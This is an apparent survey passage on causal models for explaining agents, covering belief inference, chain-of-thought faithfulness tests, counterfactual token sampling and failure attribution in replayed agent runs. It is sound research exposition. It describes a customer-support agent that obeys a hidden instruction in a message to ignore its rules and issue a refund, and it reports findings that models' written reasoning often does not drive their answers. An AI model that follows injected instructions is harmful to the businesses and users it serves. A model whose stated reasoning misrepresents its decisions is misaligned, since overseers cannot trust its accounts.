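Good predictions of the destination are also weak evidence that the inferred beliefs are right, because a version of the network with no belief variable predicted the destination about equally well. The full network got 76.1% of the beliefs right, which is less than the roughly 86.5% it would have got by always answering "open", since the pedestrians believe only about 13.5% of places to be closed.

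A fairer measure is the F1 score for the closed places, which combines the share of them the network finds and how often its "closed" labels are correct. The network scored 33.3%, while labelling every place closed would score about 24%.

### Editing a preference or a belief

To test do(preference), the researchers replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with an equal preference for the four places in another category. With half the path shown, this raised the predicted probability of that category by 34 percentage points on average. A milder edit, based on the average estimated preferences of pedestrians heading for that category, raised it by about 15 points.

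Belief edits had much less effect. When the researchers marked the true destination as closed and the other three places in its category as open, the destination's probability fell by 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 points for new ones. When they counted each pedestrian, rather than each walk, as one observation, the drop was clearly significant only for new pedestrians (p = 0.0006, compared with p = 0.052 for familiar ones).

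Doering and colleagues write that such an edit "evaluates the corresponding interventional distribution by construction". That would be true if the program re-evaluated the three equations, but it uses the goal head, a neural network trained to approximate them, and the network's outputs differ greatly from the equations' results. Under the equations, a pedestrian never chooses a place it believes closed, so an edit that makes it believe its destination is closed should reduce that destination's probability to zero. In a version of the experiment with more false beliefs, the published figures imply that the network gave the original destination an average probability of at least 8.7% before the edit, and that the edit lowered this average by 1.1 percentage points.

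The preference edits also fall short. A pedestrian who likes only food places always chooses one, so the first edit should have raised the new category's probability to 100%. The five categories tried for each walk had an average probability of at most 20% beforehand, so the average rise should have been at least 80 points, but it was 34. However, by construction, an edit can affect the prediction only through the variable the user changed.

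One likely reason for the shortfall is that the goal head also uses the current path, which in the SCM is an effect of the goal. If a pedestrian is halfway to the café when the user changes the belief to "the café is closed", the path still points towards the café. A pedestrian who had believed this from the start would have walked somewhere else. The belief estimates are also poor, so relying on them would have done little to improve the network's predictions during training.

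The researchers also made the same edits in the simulator and had it randomly choose a new goal. The network's top prediction matched this goal in 6% to 22% of cases, and in at most 9% after belief edits. No model could match a random choice every time. But after a belief edit, the simulated pedestrian chooses among the three other places in the same category, so a random guess among those three would match a third of the time.

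### One path, two explanations

The training labels came from a simulator that runs on the assumed SCM. Nobody has such labels for a real pedestrian, and a path can fit more than one combination of beliefs and preferences. Suppose two pedestrians each go to their favourite place among those they believe open:

| | Pedestrian A | Pedestrian B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers | café | canteen |
| Believes the café is | closed | open |
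| Walks to | canteen | canteen |
| Under do(believes the café is open) | café | canteen |
| Under do(prefers the café) | canteen | café |

Their paths are identical, but their explanations and the answers to both do-questions differ. Earlier paths help tell the explanations apart only if preferences stay fixed. If A used to go to the café, the network may infer that A now believes it is closed, but someone who had grown tired of the café would leave the same record. The SCM rules out such a change in preferences by assumption, much as the list of agent types determined the answer for the unknown agent in the gated room.

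Doering and colleagues acknowledge that any finite record of behaviour fits many mental states, and do not claim that behaviour alone can identify the right one. For real people, they suggest looking for indirect evidence, such as a change of route after a public announcement of a disruption. An auditor could similarly tell both pedestrians that the café is open and see whether either changes course, though this works only if they believe the auditor.

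Knowing what an agent wants is not always enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* gives an example in which a medical AI chooses between two treatments and wants the best outcome for its patients. The first treatment works for 40% of ordinary patients and the second for 60%. Some new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. The paper describes two causal models that the AI might have learned, both of which fit all the data on ordinary patients. One model implies success rates of 20% and 80% for the new patients, so the AI would choose the second treatment. The other implies 80% and 40%, so the AI would choose the first.

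### What robust behaviour reveals

So far the designer has supplied the graph of the agent's beliefs. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that under certain conditions an analyst could instead recover a causal graph from the agent's choices. If the agent keeps choosing well when someone intervenes on its environment, the analyst can use its policies under enough interventions to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects its reward.

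The proof relies on finding the point at which an agent's decision changes. Suppose a robot has to choose its tyres before it can see the street. Winter tyres earn 6 points on any street, while ordinary tyres earn 10 on a dry street and 0 on an icy one. The robot should choose winter tyres if the chance of ice is above 40%.

To find p, the chance of ice in cold weather, an auditor tells the robot that the weather is cold and that a machine will ice the street with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The auditor then raises q until the robot switches to winter tyres. If it switches at q = 0.25, then 0.25 + 0.75p = 0.4, so p is 0.2. If in warm weather it switches only at q = 0.4, then the chance of ice in warm weather is 0. The two results show that the weather affects the ice, and by how much. The full proof works backwards in this way from the variables that directly affect the reward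 to their causes.

The calculation requires the auditor to know the robot's rewards, a condition that *Math for AI safety* (2026) also stresses. If ordinary tyres earned 20 points on a dry street, the robot would switch when the chance of ice reached 70%, and a switch at q = 0.25 would mean that p was 0.6. The same behaviour fits a robot that thinks ice unlikely and one that thinks it likely but cares more about dry streets. The same problem arose with the pedestrians, and the theorem avoids it by assuming that the preferences are known.

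The agent must also choose well under a very large set of interventions, covering every variable that affects the reward, including those the agent cannot observe. Richens and Everitt measure this by the agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. The recovered model is exact for almost all environments if the regret is zero. For small regret, the model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing from the graph.

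These conditions limit what the theorem can contribute to an explanation. The recovered model describes the actual environment, and it matches the agent's beliefs only because an agent that is badly wrong would choose badly under some intervention. The delivery robot with the outdated map would not meet the conditions, even though its false belief about the distance explains its behaviour. The theorem shows that the agent's policies carry enough information for someone to reconstruct a causal model, but it does not show where in a neural network such a model is, or that the network contains anything resembling a graph. The reconstructed model is a causal Bayesian network, so it can answer questions about interventions but may not answer counterfactual questions about a particular episode.

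### Eliciting causal knowledge from agents

The 2024 theorem excludes most robots because it covers only tasks in which the agent's action does not change the parts of the environment that affect its reward. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction and presents an algorithm for recovering the causal model. The algorithm needs an "optimal policy oracle", which supplies the best policy under any intervention the analyst asks about, so a real agent that sometimes chooses badly cannot serve as one.

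*Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) sets out a research programme based on these results. In one example, a controller observes the month and decides whether to turn on a sprinkler. It earns reward for a moist lawn and loses some for wasting water. If it adapted well to changes in rainfall and the other variables, its decisions could reveal how the month affects rain and how rain and the sprinkler affect the lawn.

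The part of the programme most relevant to explanation concerns agents that do not choose optimally. Ceriscioli wants to find out what such agents believe about their environment, including which parts of it they consider safe to manipulate. This is still a plan, with no algorithm and no theorem about when it would work.

### Asking what an action is for

*Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) introduces an operator for asking which of an action's effects the agent wanted. A do-question about the action's causes does not address this directly. The paper's first example is a room whose temperature depends on the weather and a heater. The weather has no effect on the heater in the causal graph, but if someone turns the heater on whenever the room would otherwise be cold, the records will show it on more often in bad weather.

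The operator, written do⋆(heater = f(temperature)), sets the heater according to the temperature the room would have had without the agent. The resulting "structural final model" contains two copies of the SCM with the same background factors, one for what would have happened without the agent and one for what did happen. An arrow runs from the temperature in the first copy to the heater in the second, so the graph has no loop even though the agent acts to bring about an effect.

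Compagno and Zennaro simulated 10,000 cases and detected the agent from the correlation between weather and heater. However, their printed rule can leave the room cold. It turns the heater on if the room would be cold and off otherwise, but in the simulation the heater is already on half the time by chance. If it is on in cold weather, the room would be warm, so the rule switches it off. A rule that changes the heater only when the room would be cold avoids this and still produces the correlation.

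In their second example, smoking causes both pleasure and tar in the lungs, and the question is whether people smoke to get the pleasure or the tar. An experimenter could remove the pleasure and see whether people stop, then remove the tar and see whether they continue. Moving the reward pill in the maze tested an agent's goal in much the same way.

The method assumes that the investigator has the right causal graph, because a correlation between weather and heater could also come from an arrow or a common cause that the graph omits. A thermostat would produce the same pattern, so the test can show that something responds to the temperature but not that it has intentions in any richer sense. An agent that set the heater at random would produce no correlation, so the absence of one does not rule out an agent.

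Compagno and Zennaro also assume that the agent knows the true causal graph and acts before the background factors change. The smoking experiment depends on this knowledge because a smoker who does not know that a cigarette will give no pleasure will still light it. Like the robustness theorem, the method therefore does not cover agents that act on false beliefs, a case Compagno and Zennaro leave to future work.

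## Interventions on the reasoning and actions of language-model agents

A language-model agent often writes out its reasoning before it answers or acts, but this reasoning doesn't explain the answer if the model would have given the same one whatever it had written, which might be the case. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) tests for this by replacing one reasoning step with a contradictory one and letting the model continue from there.

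### Contradicting a reasoning step

In this SCM, q is the query, s₁ to sₙ are the reasoning steps, a is the answer and θ stands for the model's parameters:

- sᵢ := f(q, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁; θ) + noise
- a := g(q, s₁, …, sₙ; θ)

The graph is easy to draw because it follows the order in which the model writes. Anything written earlier can affect anything written later, so a query, five reasoning steps and an answer give a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables, 21 in all. Any other language model that wrote five steps would have the same graph. What is particular to this agent lies in f and g, which are the entire neural network, so the SCM does not summarise how the agent works. Re-evaluating its equations means running the model, and a person learns about the agent only from the results of particular interventions.

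To perform do(sₖ = s′ₖ), a second model rewrites step k by flipping its logic, reversing a fact, negating a premise or swapping cause and effect. The agent then writes new versions of the later steps and a new answer, a*. The faithfulness score is

φ = 1 − S(a, a*)

where S is the similarity of the two answers, from 0 to 1. A score near 0 means that the edit made almost no difference. If the edit was strong and the similarity still exceeds a threshold, Khanzadeh counts a violation.

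The experiments used an agent based on GPT-4o and a set of 500 queries. Each edit flipped the logic of the first step, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how similar the answers were.

| Type of question | Mean faithfulness score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case, an edit forced the agent to start from the premise that humans do not cause global warming. Its final answer was still nearly identical to the original (similarity 0.97). Khanzadeh concludes that, for familiar facts, the written reasoning is "Reasoning Theater" and the answer comes from what the model learned in training.

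The paper also reports an overall violation rate of 76.7% from 30 audited traces. The table must include traces beyond those 30, because a rate that rounds to 96% needs at least 23 traces and one that rounds to 92% needs at least 12 more, for a total of at least 35. An auditor would need to know how many queries were used to calculate each figure.

### What an unchanged answer shows

Khanzadeh reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original answer, and takes this as evidence that the reasoning doesn't affect the answer. It could equally be evidence that it does. Suppose an edit changes "12 boxes of 6 make 72" to "12 boxes of 6 make 62", and the model then writes "that should be 72". The answer stays the same, possibly because of the written correction. To test this, an auditor would have to block the correction as well, but Khanzadeh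 leaves edits to several steps for future work.

Backup causes are another difficulty, as in the example of Suzy's and Billy's rocks. The written steps may have produced an answer that the model would otherwise have recalled from memory. A low score shows that the edited step was not necessary for the answer, but the step may still have influenced it.

The replacement may also be a sentence that the model would never write. The test then measures how the model responds to such a sentence in its reasoning, which may differ from how it responds to sentences it would normally write.

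High scores are also hard to interpret, because the agent resamples the later steps and its answer could change even without an edit. The paper doesn't report how similar two unedited runs are. If two runs on the same mathematics problem had an average similarity of 0.7, the published similarity of 0.671 after an edit would be little evidence that the edit affected the answer.

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) describes a test with a placebo control. One version of each task changes an intermediate value, and another makes an edit that preserves the meaning. A separate program computes the correct answer for the changed value, so the researchers can check whether the model reaches that answer rather than merely changing its answer.

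### Keeping the sampling noise fixed

A placebo shows how much of the change, on average, is due to chance. To find out what would have happened on a particular occasion, the auditor has to keep the chance events the same.

The "+ noise" in Khanzadeh's equation cannot be taken literally, because nobody can add a number to a sentence. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The network gives every possible token a probability, and a sampler picks one at random. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, and Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, turn the sampler into a structural equation with the Gumbel-max method:

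next token := the token t with the largest value of log p(t) + u(t)

Here p(t) is the token's probability and u(t) is a random number, drawn separately for each token from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The formula picks each token with exactly probability p(t), and all the randomness comes from the u's. To compute a counterfactual, the program changes the text, has the network compute new probabilities, and reuses the old u's.

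Suppose an agent that handles refund requests chooses among three words. The table shows its original choice and its choice after each of two possible edits to its earlier reasoning. The noise is the same throughout.

| | approve | deny | escalate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise u | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.1 | |
| Original probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | |
| log p + u | −0.49 | 0.20 | −1.51 | deny |
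| Probability after a small edit | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| log p + u | −0.31 | 0.20 | −2.20 | deny |
| Probability after a large edit | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | |
| log p + u | 0.04 | −0.90 | −2.90 | approve |

On this occasion, the small edit would have made no difference, and the large one would have turned the denial into an approval. With fresh noise, an auditor would see a word other than "deny" 70% of the time, whether or not they made the small edit.

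The method has a property called counterfactual stability. The choice can switch to another word only if the edit multiplies that word's probability by a larger factor than the original word's. The small edit multiplies the probability of "approve" by 1.2, "deny" by 1 and "escalate" by 0.5, so the choice could have switched from "deny" to "approve", but no value of the noise could have switched it to "escalate".

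Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh sampling noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence stayed the same, but the ending changed from bitter regret to a reunion with a lost love. Because the noise was the same, the change of name must have caused the new ending. To reuse the noise, the program saves the state of the random number generator at every token. Restarting from the same seed would not be enough, because the edited run begins partway through the text and the noise would be applied to the wrong tokens.

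If nobody saved the noise, we can still infer something about it from the text. Ravfogel and colleagues draw random values for the u's that are consistent with each token in the text having been selected. Many sets of values fit, so the result is a range of possible counterfactuals. They used this method to study a parameter edit meant to make a model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. The edit also changed about 10–15% of the text in sentences on unrelated subjects.

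The counterfactual also depends on the sampler. Another common method draws one number between 0 and 1 and gives each word a stretch of that range. In the refund example, "approve" originally has the stretch from 0 to 0.5 and "deny" the stretch from 0.5 to 0.8, so a draw of 0.55 gives "deny". After the small edit, "approve" extends to 0.6, and the same draw gives "approve". The two samplers produce the same probabilities in every situation but give different answers about this occasion, like the headwind and tailwind models of the delivery robot. Unlike the wind on a past trip, the sampler is code that an auditor can ask to see. If the agent doesn't use a Gumbel-max sampler, an answer computed with Gumbel noise describes a different program.

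### Adding an environment

An agent that acts on the world also needs an equation for how the world responds. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, study an agent that configures a mobile phone network. An operator might ask for a test with eight users under one scheduling rule, and later wonder what the report would have said under another. The SCM has three equations:

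- action := model(request, noise A)
- measurements := network(action, noise B)
- report := model(request, action, measurements, noise C)

The first and third are exact, because they are the program the agent runs, and the system records their noise. The second is a simulator that only approximates the network. Its noise must represent all the radio conditions that day, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate it from the action and the measurements.

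The "real" network in the experiments was a detailed simulator, which the researchers could rerun with the same seed to get the true counterfactual. The method's own simulator had simpler radio and traffic models. Over 100 test cases, the method's average error in predicted data rates was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for rerunning the detailed simulator with the new request and fresh noise. The simpler model was more accurate because it used noise matched to the original run.

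GPT-4 judged the method's report closest to the true one in 92 of the 100 cases. The printed judging template lists the method's report first, which could have favoured it, but the data rates support the same conclusion.

The method can also produce a set of candidate reports that is guaranteed to contain at least one acceptable report with a chosen probability, though the guarantee doesn't identify which one. It also relies on a collection of past cases with known counterfactual reports. The researchers had these only because their network was simulated, and an operator of a real network can't recreate past radio conditions.

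### When fixed noise favours the wrong word

Reusing noise keeps the agent's words as close as possible to the original, but the same word can mean different things in different situations. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a text adventure in which the agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, the agent meets a lion in the jungle instead, and option 2 is to face the lion. Since the agent wrote "2" the first time, the inferred noise favours "2", and the counterfactual agent becomes more likely to confront the lion.

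Their remedy is an extra variable, Y, for what an action means in its situation:

- Y := meaning(action, situation, noise)

In the example, Y represents whether the action is brave or cautious. Given a cautious action in the bear scene, the program calculates how likely caution would then be in the lion scene and divides that probability among the cautious options in proportion to their original probabilities. Suppose the agent ordinarily chooses options 1, 2 and 3 in the lion scene with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and only option 2 is brave. If the observation raises the probability of caution from 0.5 to 0.9, the new probabilities are 0.54, 0.10 and 0.36.

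Pona and colleagues tested this on short biographies by GPT-2 XL, after an edit to the model's internal state meant to change the person's gender. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and in 40% when they reused token noise. The comparison favours their method because it uses the original profession as an input and is then scored on preserving it.

The printed equations also seem not to match the published results for MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures. Fixed annotations in these games determine what each option means, so Y has no noise of its own. Observing Y would then give no information to carry over to the new scene, and the probabilities should stay the same, but they change in the published example. The program presumably treats the agent as drawing a meaning first and then an action that fits it. That may be a sensible way to describe a cautious character,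 but the agent's own program draws tokens without first drawing a meaning.

The choice is therefore between an exact answer about the sampler and an approximate one about the agent's tendencies. An auditor can't tell from reruns which is better, because Pona and colleagues prove that their counterfactuals, averaged over the noise, match the ordinary results of the intervention. An auditor can still dispute the choice of Y. If Y recorded whether the agent stays put rather than whether it is cautious, hiding from the bear could make facing the lion more likely again.

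### Replaying an event log

Another proposal, Rovai's *Deterministic Event-Graph Substrates as World Models for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), avoids sampling. It stores everything that happens as a log of small, dated changes to a database. To answer a what-if question, a program copies the log up to a chosen moment, inserts a change, and replays from there by fixed rules. Anyone can inspect each entry, and the same log always gives the same answer.

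To answer a question about removing an object, the program traces an event back through earlier events that involved the same objects, and may not need to replay anything. If the removed object appears anywhere in that history, the answer is that the event would not have happened.

This works only if the log contains every relevant event and removing the object creates no new ones (a closed-world assumption). Suppose ball B knocks ball A off course just before A would have hit ball C. Without B, A would hit C, but the log doesn't contain that collision. The rule can also wrongly treat a collision as depending on B. If B only brushes A while A is heading for C, B is in the collision's history, but A might have hit C anyway.

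On CLEVRER, a benchmark of videos of colliding objects, Rovai's program scored 99.9% on questions about what led to an event. On questions about removing an object, it scored 48.0% with the tracing rule alone. Adding a rule of thumb for new collisions raised this to 59.9%, well below the 75.6% of a neural network that had learned how the objects move. The program also scored 100% on a new benchmark about characters in a simulated village, but the program's own replay defined the correct answers there.

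A log can restore the state of a language-model agent's surroundings, but someone has to run the model again to find out what it would have written next.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Several systems from 2026 intervene on an agent's reasoning and actions to find out where it went wrong. In *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), a customer-support agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides on a refund, pays the customer and then sends a polite reply. Blaming the payment would be a mistake, because the agent had already decided on the refund by then.

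Shah's program can force an action, change what a tool returned, edit the agent's history or swap in another model. Its main test is a milder intervention that keeps everything before a given step, has the same model redo that step, and lets the agent continue from there many times. If the bad outcome becomes rarer, the step mattered. The replacement is always something the model might have written, which avoids the bizarre sentences used in the Ariadne test.

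But redoing an early step also redoes all the later ones. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) uses an artificial chain of four steps, each 0 or 1, to show how misleading this can be. Steps 0 and 2 are coin flips that affect nothing. Step 1, a document retrieval, is also a coin flip. Step 3, a tool call, copies step 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the opposite value. The outcome is the average of steps 1 and 3. In the observed run, steps 1 and 3 were both 1, so the outcome was 1.

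| Step redone | Change in outcome, later noise fresh | Change in outcome, later noise fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no influence) | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1 (retrieval) | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 (no influence) | −0.05 | 0 |
| 3 (tool call) | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When steps are rerun with fresh noise, the irrelevant step 0 looks exactly as important as the retrieval, because rerunning it leads the agent to redo the retrieval too. To avoid this problem, Shah blames the latest step that still has a clear effect. On this chain, Shah's rule picked the tool call in all 60 of Mahale's test runs, while the fixed-noise method picked the retrieval in 52 of them. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because the tool call is the last point at which the outcome could have changed and the retrieval is the step whose own action made the difference.

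Holding the noise fixed can also miss a step's influence, so a measured effect of zero does not rule out that the step was responsible. In about one run in ten, the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval. One of the two is then always 1 and the other 0, so the outcome is 0.5 whatever the retrieval returns. The measured effect of the retrieval is therefore zero, even though the retrieval determines both values. The measured effect is also zero if the model is certain of its choice, because redoing the step always gives the same action.

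Some failures happen only when two bad steps occur together. Redoing either step prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible. Shah divides the blame with the Shapley value, which averages a step's contribution over every combination of other steps held fixed or redone. In an artificial example with two equally responsible steps, this gave shares of 0.44 and 0.45. Shah tested the method's accuracy only on artificial examples like this one, and the demonstrations used simulated tools because real actions, such as issuing a refund, can't be repeated fifty times.

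### Repairing a failed run

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) looks for a single action that, if changed, would have led the agent to succeed. The agents do office work for a simulated online shop. After a failure, a second model reads the record and proposes one replacement action. The program restores the shop to its exact state before that step, makes the change, and lets the original agent continue five times. From the success rate of these runs, it subtracts a placebo, which is the success rate when the agent continues five times from its own original action.

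As a placebo, the researchers restarted failed runs at random steps without changing anything, and the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as a cause if any of several replacements turns failure into success. If later steps involve chance and an agent recovers unaided at the same rate, at least one of three useless replacements would appear to work 62% of the time.

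Thirteen leading models diagnosed 62 failures. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, though none of the differences between models was statistically clear. In one failed run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Nine models rewrote the email, and with each rewrite the agent succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one for the placebo. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five attempts, compared with none for the placebo. Because both repairs work, the run has no single decisive step. Canale and Soulis therefore claim to measure effective repairs, which need not correct the original cause of the failure.

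Replaying a conversation with a person is harder, because researchers can't return the person to an earlier state. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of the model's earlier replies and then replays the user's later messages unchanged, although the user might have responded differently to the new reply.

### Checking that the replay is faithful

All these methods assume that a restored run would continue like the original if nothing were changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this assumption in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), using a fixed script in place of the model. They saved an environment in 24 states, restored each one into a program started with the same seed, and compared how it continued with the original run. The saved copies had identical digital fingerprints, and five restorations of the same state always agreed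 with one another. But the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

The saved copy omitted the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that too, every restored run matched the original. An auditor should therefore compare restored runs with the original, because they can match each other without matching it. The final grades were the same in every condition, so checking only whether the task succeeded would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no reports of a measured rate of agreement for the earlier replay methods they reviewed. ReplayRCA, which is not in their review, checks that every recorded observation recurs exactly before it changes anything.

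The language model itself may also produce different outputs from the same prompt. Mahale cites an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with random sampling switched off, produced 80 different texts because the varying load on the server slightly altered the arithmetic. Special software can prevent this, but an auditor who reaches the model only through a company's website can't install it.

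To rerun an agent's decision, an outsider would need the exact model and server software, everything the agent had read at each step, and the sampling noise. The law does not yet require companies to keep even ordinary logs. Mahale points out that people in the European Union affected by certain high-risk AI decisions have had a right to an explanation since 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed the record-keeping duty for those systems until 2 December 2027.

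## Judging afterwards what an agent could have done

After an accident, investigators often ask whether someone could have prevented it. They can use an SCM to look for a do-operation that turns the bad outcome into a good one. Finding one doesn't show that anyone could have prevented the accident, because the do-operator can force any variable to any value, including values that nobody could have brought about. *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals* (Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield, 2026) calls this the "intervention–feasibility gap" and proposes a way to close it.

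### An alarm and a short response window

Their example has four yes-or-no variables. A is 1 if an alarm sounds, T is 1 if the response window is long enough, H is 1 if the human operator aborts, and B is 1 if harm follows. There are two equations:

- H := A and T
- B := not H

In the episode under investigation, the alarm sounded but the window was too short.

| | A | T | H | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
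| Actual episode | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| do(H = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| do(T = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under do(H = 1) there is no harm, so by Halpern's definition the operator's failure to abort is an actual cause of the harm. But nobody could have carried out this intervention. The operator did not abort because the window was short, and do(H = 1) deletes the equation that makes aborting depend on the window. The result therefore does not show that the operator could have prevented the harm.

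The harm also disappears under do(T = 1), which points the investigation to whatever made the window short, such as fast automation, a slow interface or a late warning. The SCM itself does not mark one of these interventions as possible and the other as impossible.

The same gap appears when a bank refuses a loan and tells the applicant what would have changed the decision. If the bank approves everyone whose score reaches a threshold, a program can search for the smallest change in the applicant's details that would raise the score enough. The program might correctly calculate that the smallest change is to have spent three more years in the same job, which the applicant cannot now do.

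### What counts as being able to act

A resource-aware SCM keeps the original equations and adds, for each agent, the variables it controls, its available actions, the resources each action requires, and a condition, or "gate", that must hold before the agent can take that action. A resource can be time or money, or something that only one agent can hold at once, such as a lock. The gate can depend on what the agent observes, so that investigators do not judge an agent by facts it could not see.

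An agent could have prevented the harm only if it could have carried out a sequence of actions, starting from the actual situation, that avoided the harm. At every step, the gate must be open and the agent must be able to meet the cost. With the chosen values forced, the equations must then give an outcome without the harm. Such a sequence is a witness for the claim that the agent could have done otherwise. Chakraborty and colleagues also require that no lower-cost sequence would have worked.

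In the alarm case the operator controls H, and a natural gate for aborting is that the alarm has sounded and the window is long enough. The gate was closed, so the operator had no sequence that would have prevented the harm. But who appears responsible can depend on when the model starts. Suppose an engineer could have lengthened the window the day before with two hours' work. Then "the engineer sets T to 1" is a witness if the investigators start their model on that day, but if they start it when the alarm sounds, nobody could have prevented the harm.

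Some outcomes require several people to act. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a system that pauses only if enough designated people approve. Suppose three of five people must approve. An attacker exploits the system, nobody approves a pause, and a loss follows. Forcing the system to pause would have prevented the loss, but no single person controls the pause variable. Any three of the five could have prevented the loss together, but only while the approval window was open.

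That is a sensible account of what the five people could do, but an awkward basis for assigning responsibility. The paper defines a responsibility witness only for a single agent. If all five ignored the attack, each could correctly say that one approval would have changed nothing. Someone would still have to decide how to divide responsibility among people who could have acted together.

The definition also requires only that a successful sequence exists, not that the agent had any way to find it. Suppose an operator can stop a machine by entering a four-digit code but does not know the code. The operator could physically enter the right digits, so counts as able to stop the machine, although a guess has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. A modeller can avoid this result by closing the gate to anyone who has not seen the code, but the definition does not require this.

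### Finding a sequence and checking one

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a group of agents has a successful sequence of at most a given length. An auditor can easily check a proposed sequence by going through it step by step, confirming that the agent controls the variable, that the gate is open and that the agent has the resources the step requires, and recomputing the equations. Finding a sequence can be very hard, because the auditor may have to search a huge number of combinations. For example, 40 on/off switches have about a trillion possible settings. Most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid a long search in every case.

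This makes an accusation easier to support than a defence. A company that blames an operator can give the auditor one sequence of actions, which the auditor can check quickly. An operator who replies that nothing would have worked has to rule out every sequence, and in general there may be no short proof that none would have worked. The auditor should therefore expect the accuser to produce the sequence. In a small case the auditor can try every sequence, and the alarm case has only one action to try. For larger cases, Chakraborty and colleagues suggest using existing solvers for logical formulas and issuing certificates that other software can check.

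A valid sequence still depends on the gates and costs in the model. If the company's model opens the gate for aborting whenever the window lasts at least two seconds, then according to the model, an operator who had three seconds could have aborted. That conclusion is wrong if people need five seconds. An auditor can test the two-second threshold by timing other operators at the same console.

### Counterfactuals that an experiment can sample

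Timing other operators shows how often people manage to abort, but not what this operator would have done with more time. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) notes that an SCM gives such a question a definite meaning even if no available experiment can answer it. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) works out which counterfactual questions an experiment can answer.

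A counterfactual distribution is called realizable if an experimenter can draw samples from it by physical actions. The experimenter has to obtain every value the question mentions for each case, such as a patient or a car journey. The main constraint is that a case can go through each causal mechanism only once. For example, a patient who has taken a drug cannot undo having taken it. An antidote would not restore the original conditions either, because the patient may have developed a tolerance.

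Some counterfactuals are realizable despite this constraint. In one example, a government team audits software that issues speeding tickets from traffic-camera footage, and suspects it penalises certain car colours. Colour might also affect tickets indirectly, because other drivers and pedestrians may react to a red car in ways that change its speed. The team therefore wants to know how often the software would have ticketed blue cars if they had looked red to it but had driven exactly as they did.

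That question concerns a car that appears red in the software's input but blue to everyone on the road. The team can sample such cases by recolouring blue cars red in the footage. If the software tickets 10% of the blue cars in the original footage and 13% of them after recolouring, the direct effect of colour for these cars is 3 percentage points. The edit must change everything the software could use to identify the colour, and nothing else that affects its decision.

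An experimenter can also record an agent's choice and then override it at random. Raghavan and Bareinboim's 2024 technical report, *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making*, applies this to a simulated drug court, where a judge picks a programme for each offender but a random draw decides which one the offender attends. The delivery robot's owner could similarly log each time it chooses to recharge and, at random, sometimes send it out anyway. This would show how trips turn out when the robot had chosen to recharge.

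The question about the operator is whether someone who had a short window and did not abort would have aborted with a long one. A sample would have to contain the same person's response to the same emergency under both conditions. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that no experiment can provide such a sample, however precisely the experimenter can intervene.

An experiment can still narrow down the answer. Suppose a trial assigns windows at random, and 20% of operators abort with a short window and 60% with a long one. Out of 100 operators, 80 would fail to abort with a short window. With a long window, 60 would abort. At most 20 of those 60 would also have aborted with a short window, so between 40 and 60 of the 80 would have aborted if given more time. If the operator under investigation resembles those in the trial, the probability that a longer window would have helped is between 50% and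 75%.

To get a single number, the auditor has to assume something the trial cannot show. If everyone who would abort with a short window would also abort with a longer one, the answer is exactly 50%. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) classifies a "no harm" condition of this kind as an assumption that no trial can measure. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) notes that experiments cannot determine such probabilities without further assumptions.

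Software is different because an auditor may be able to run it twice. In their conference slides, Raghavan and Bareinboim say they are not considering simulators or open-source language models. An auditor with a copy of the ticket software can give it both versions of the same footage and compare the decisions. An auditor can answer the same kind of question about a language-model agent's past decision by replaying the agent exactly. The auditor still cannot determine the operator's response to a longer window.

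### Two graphs for the same log

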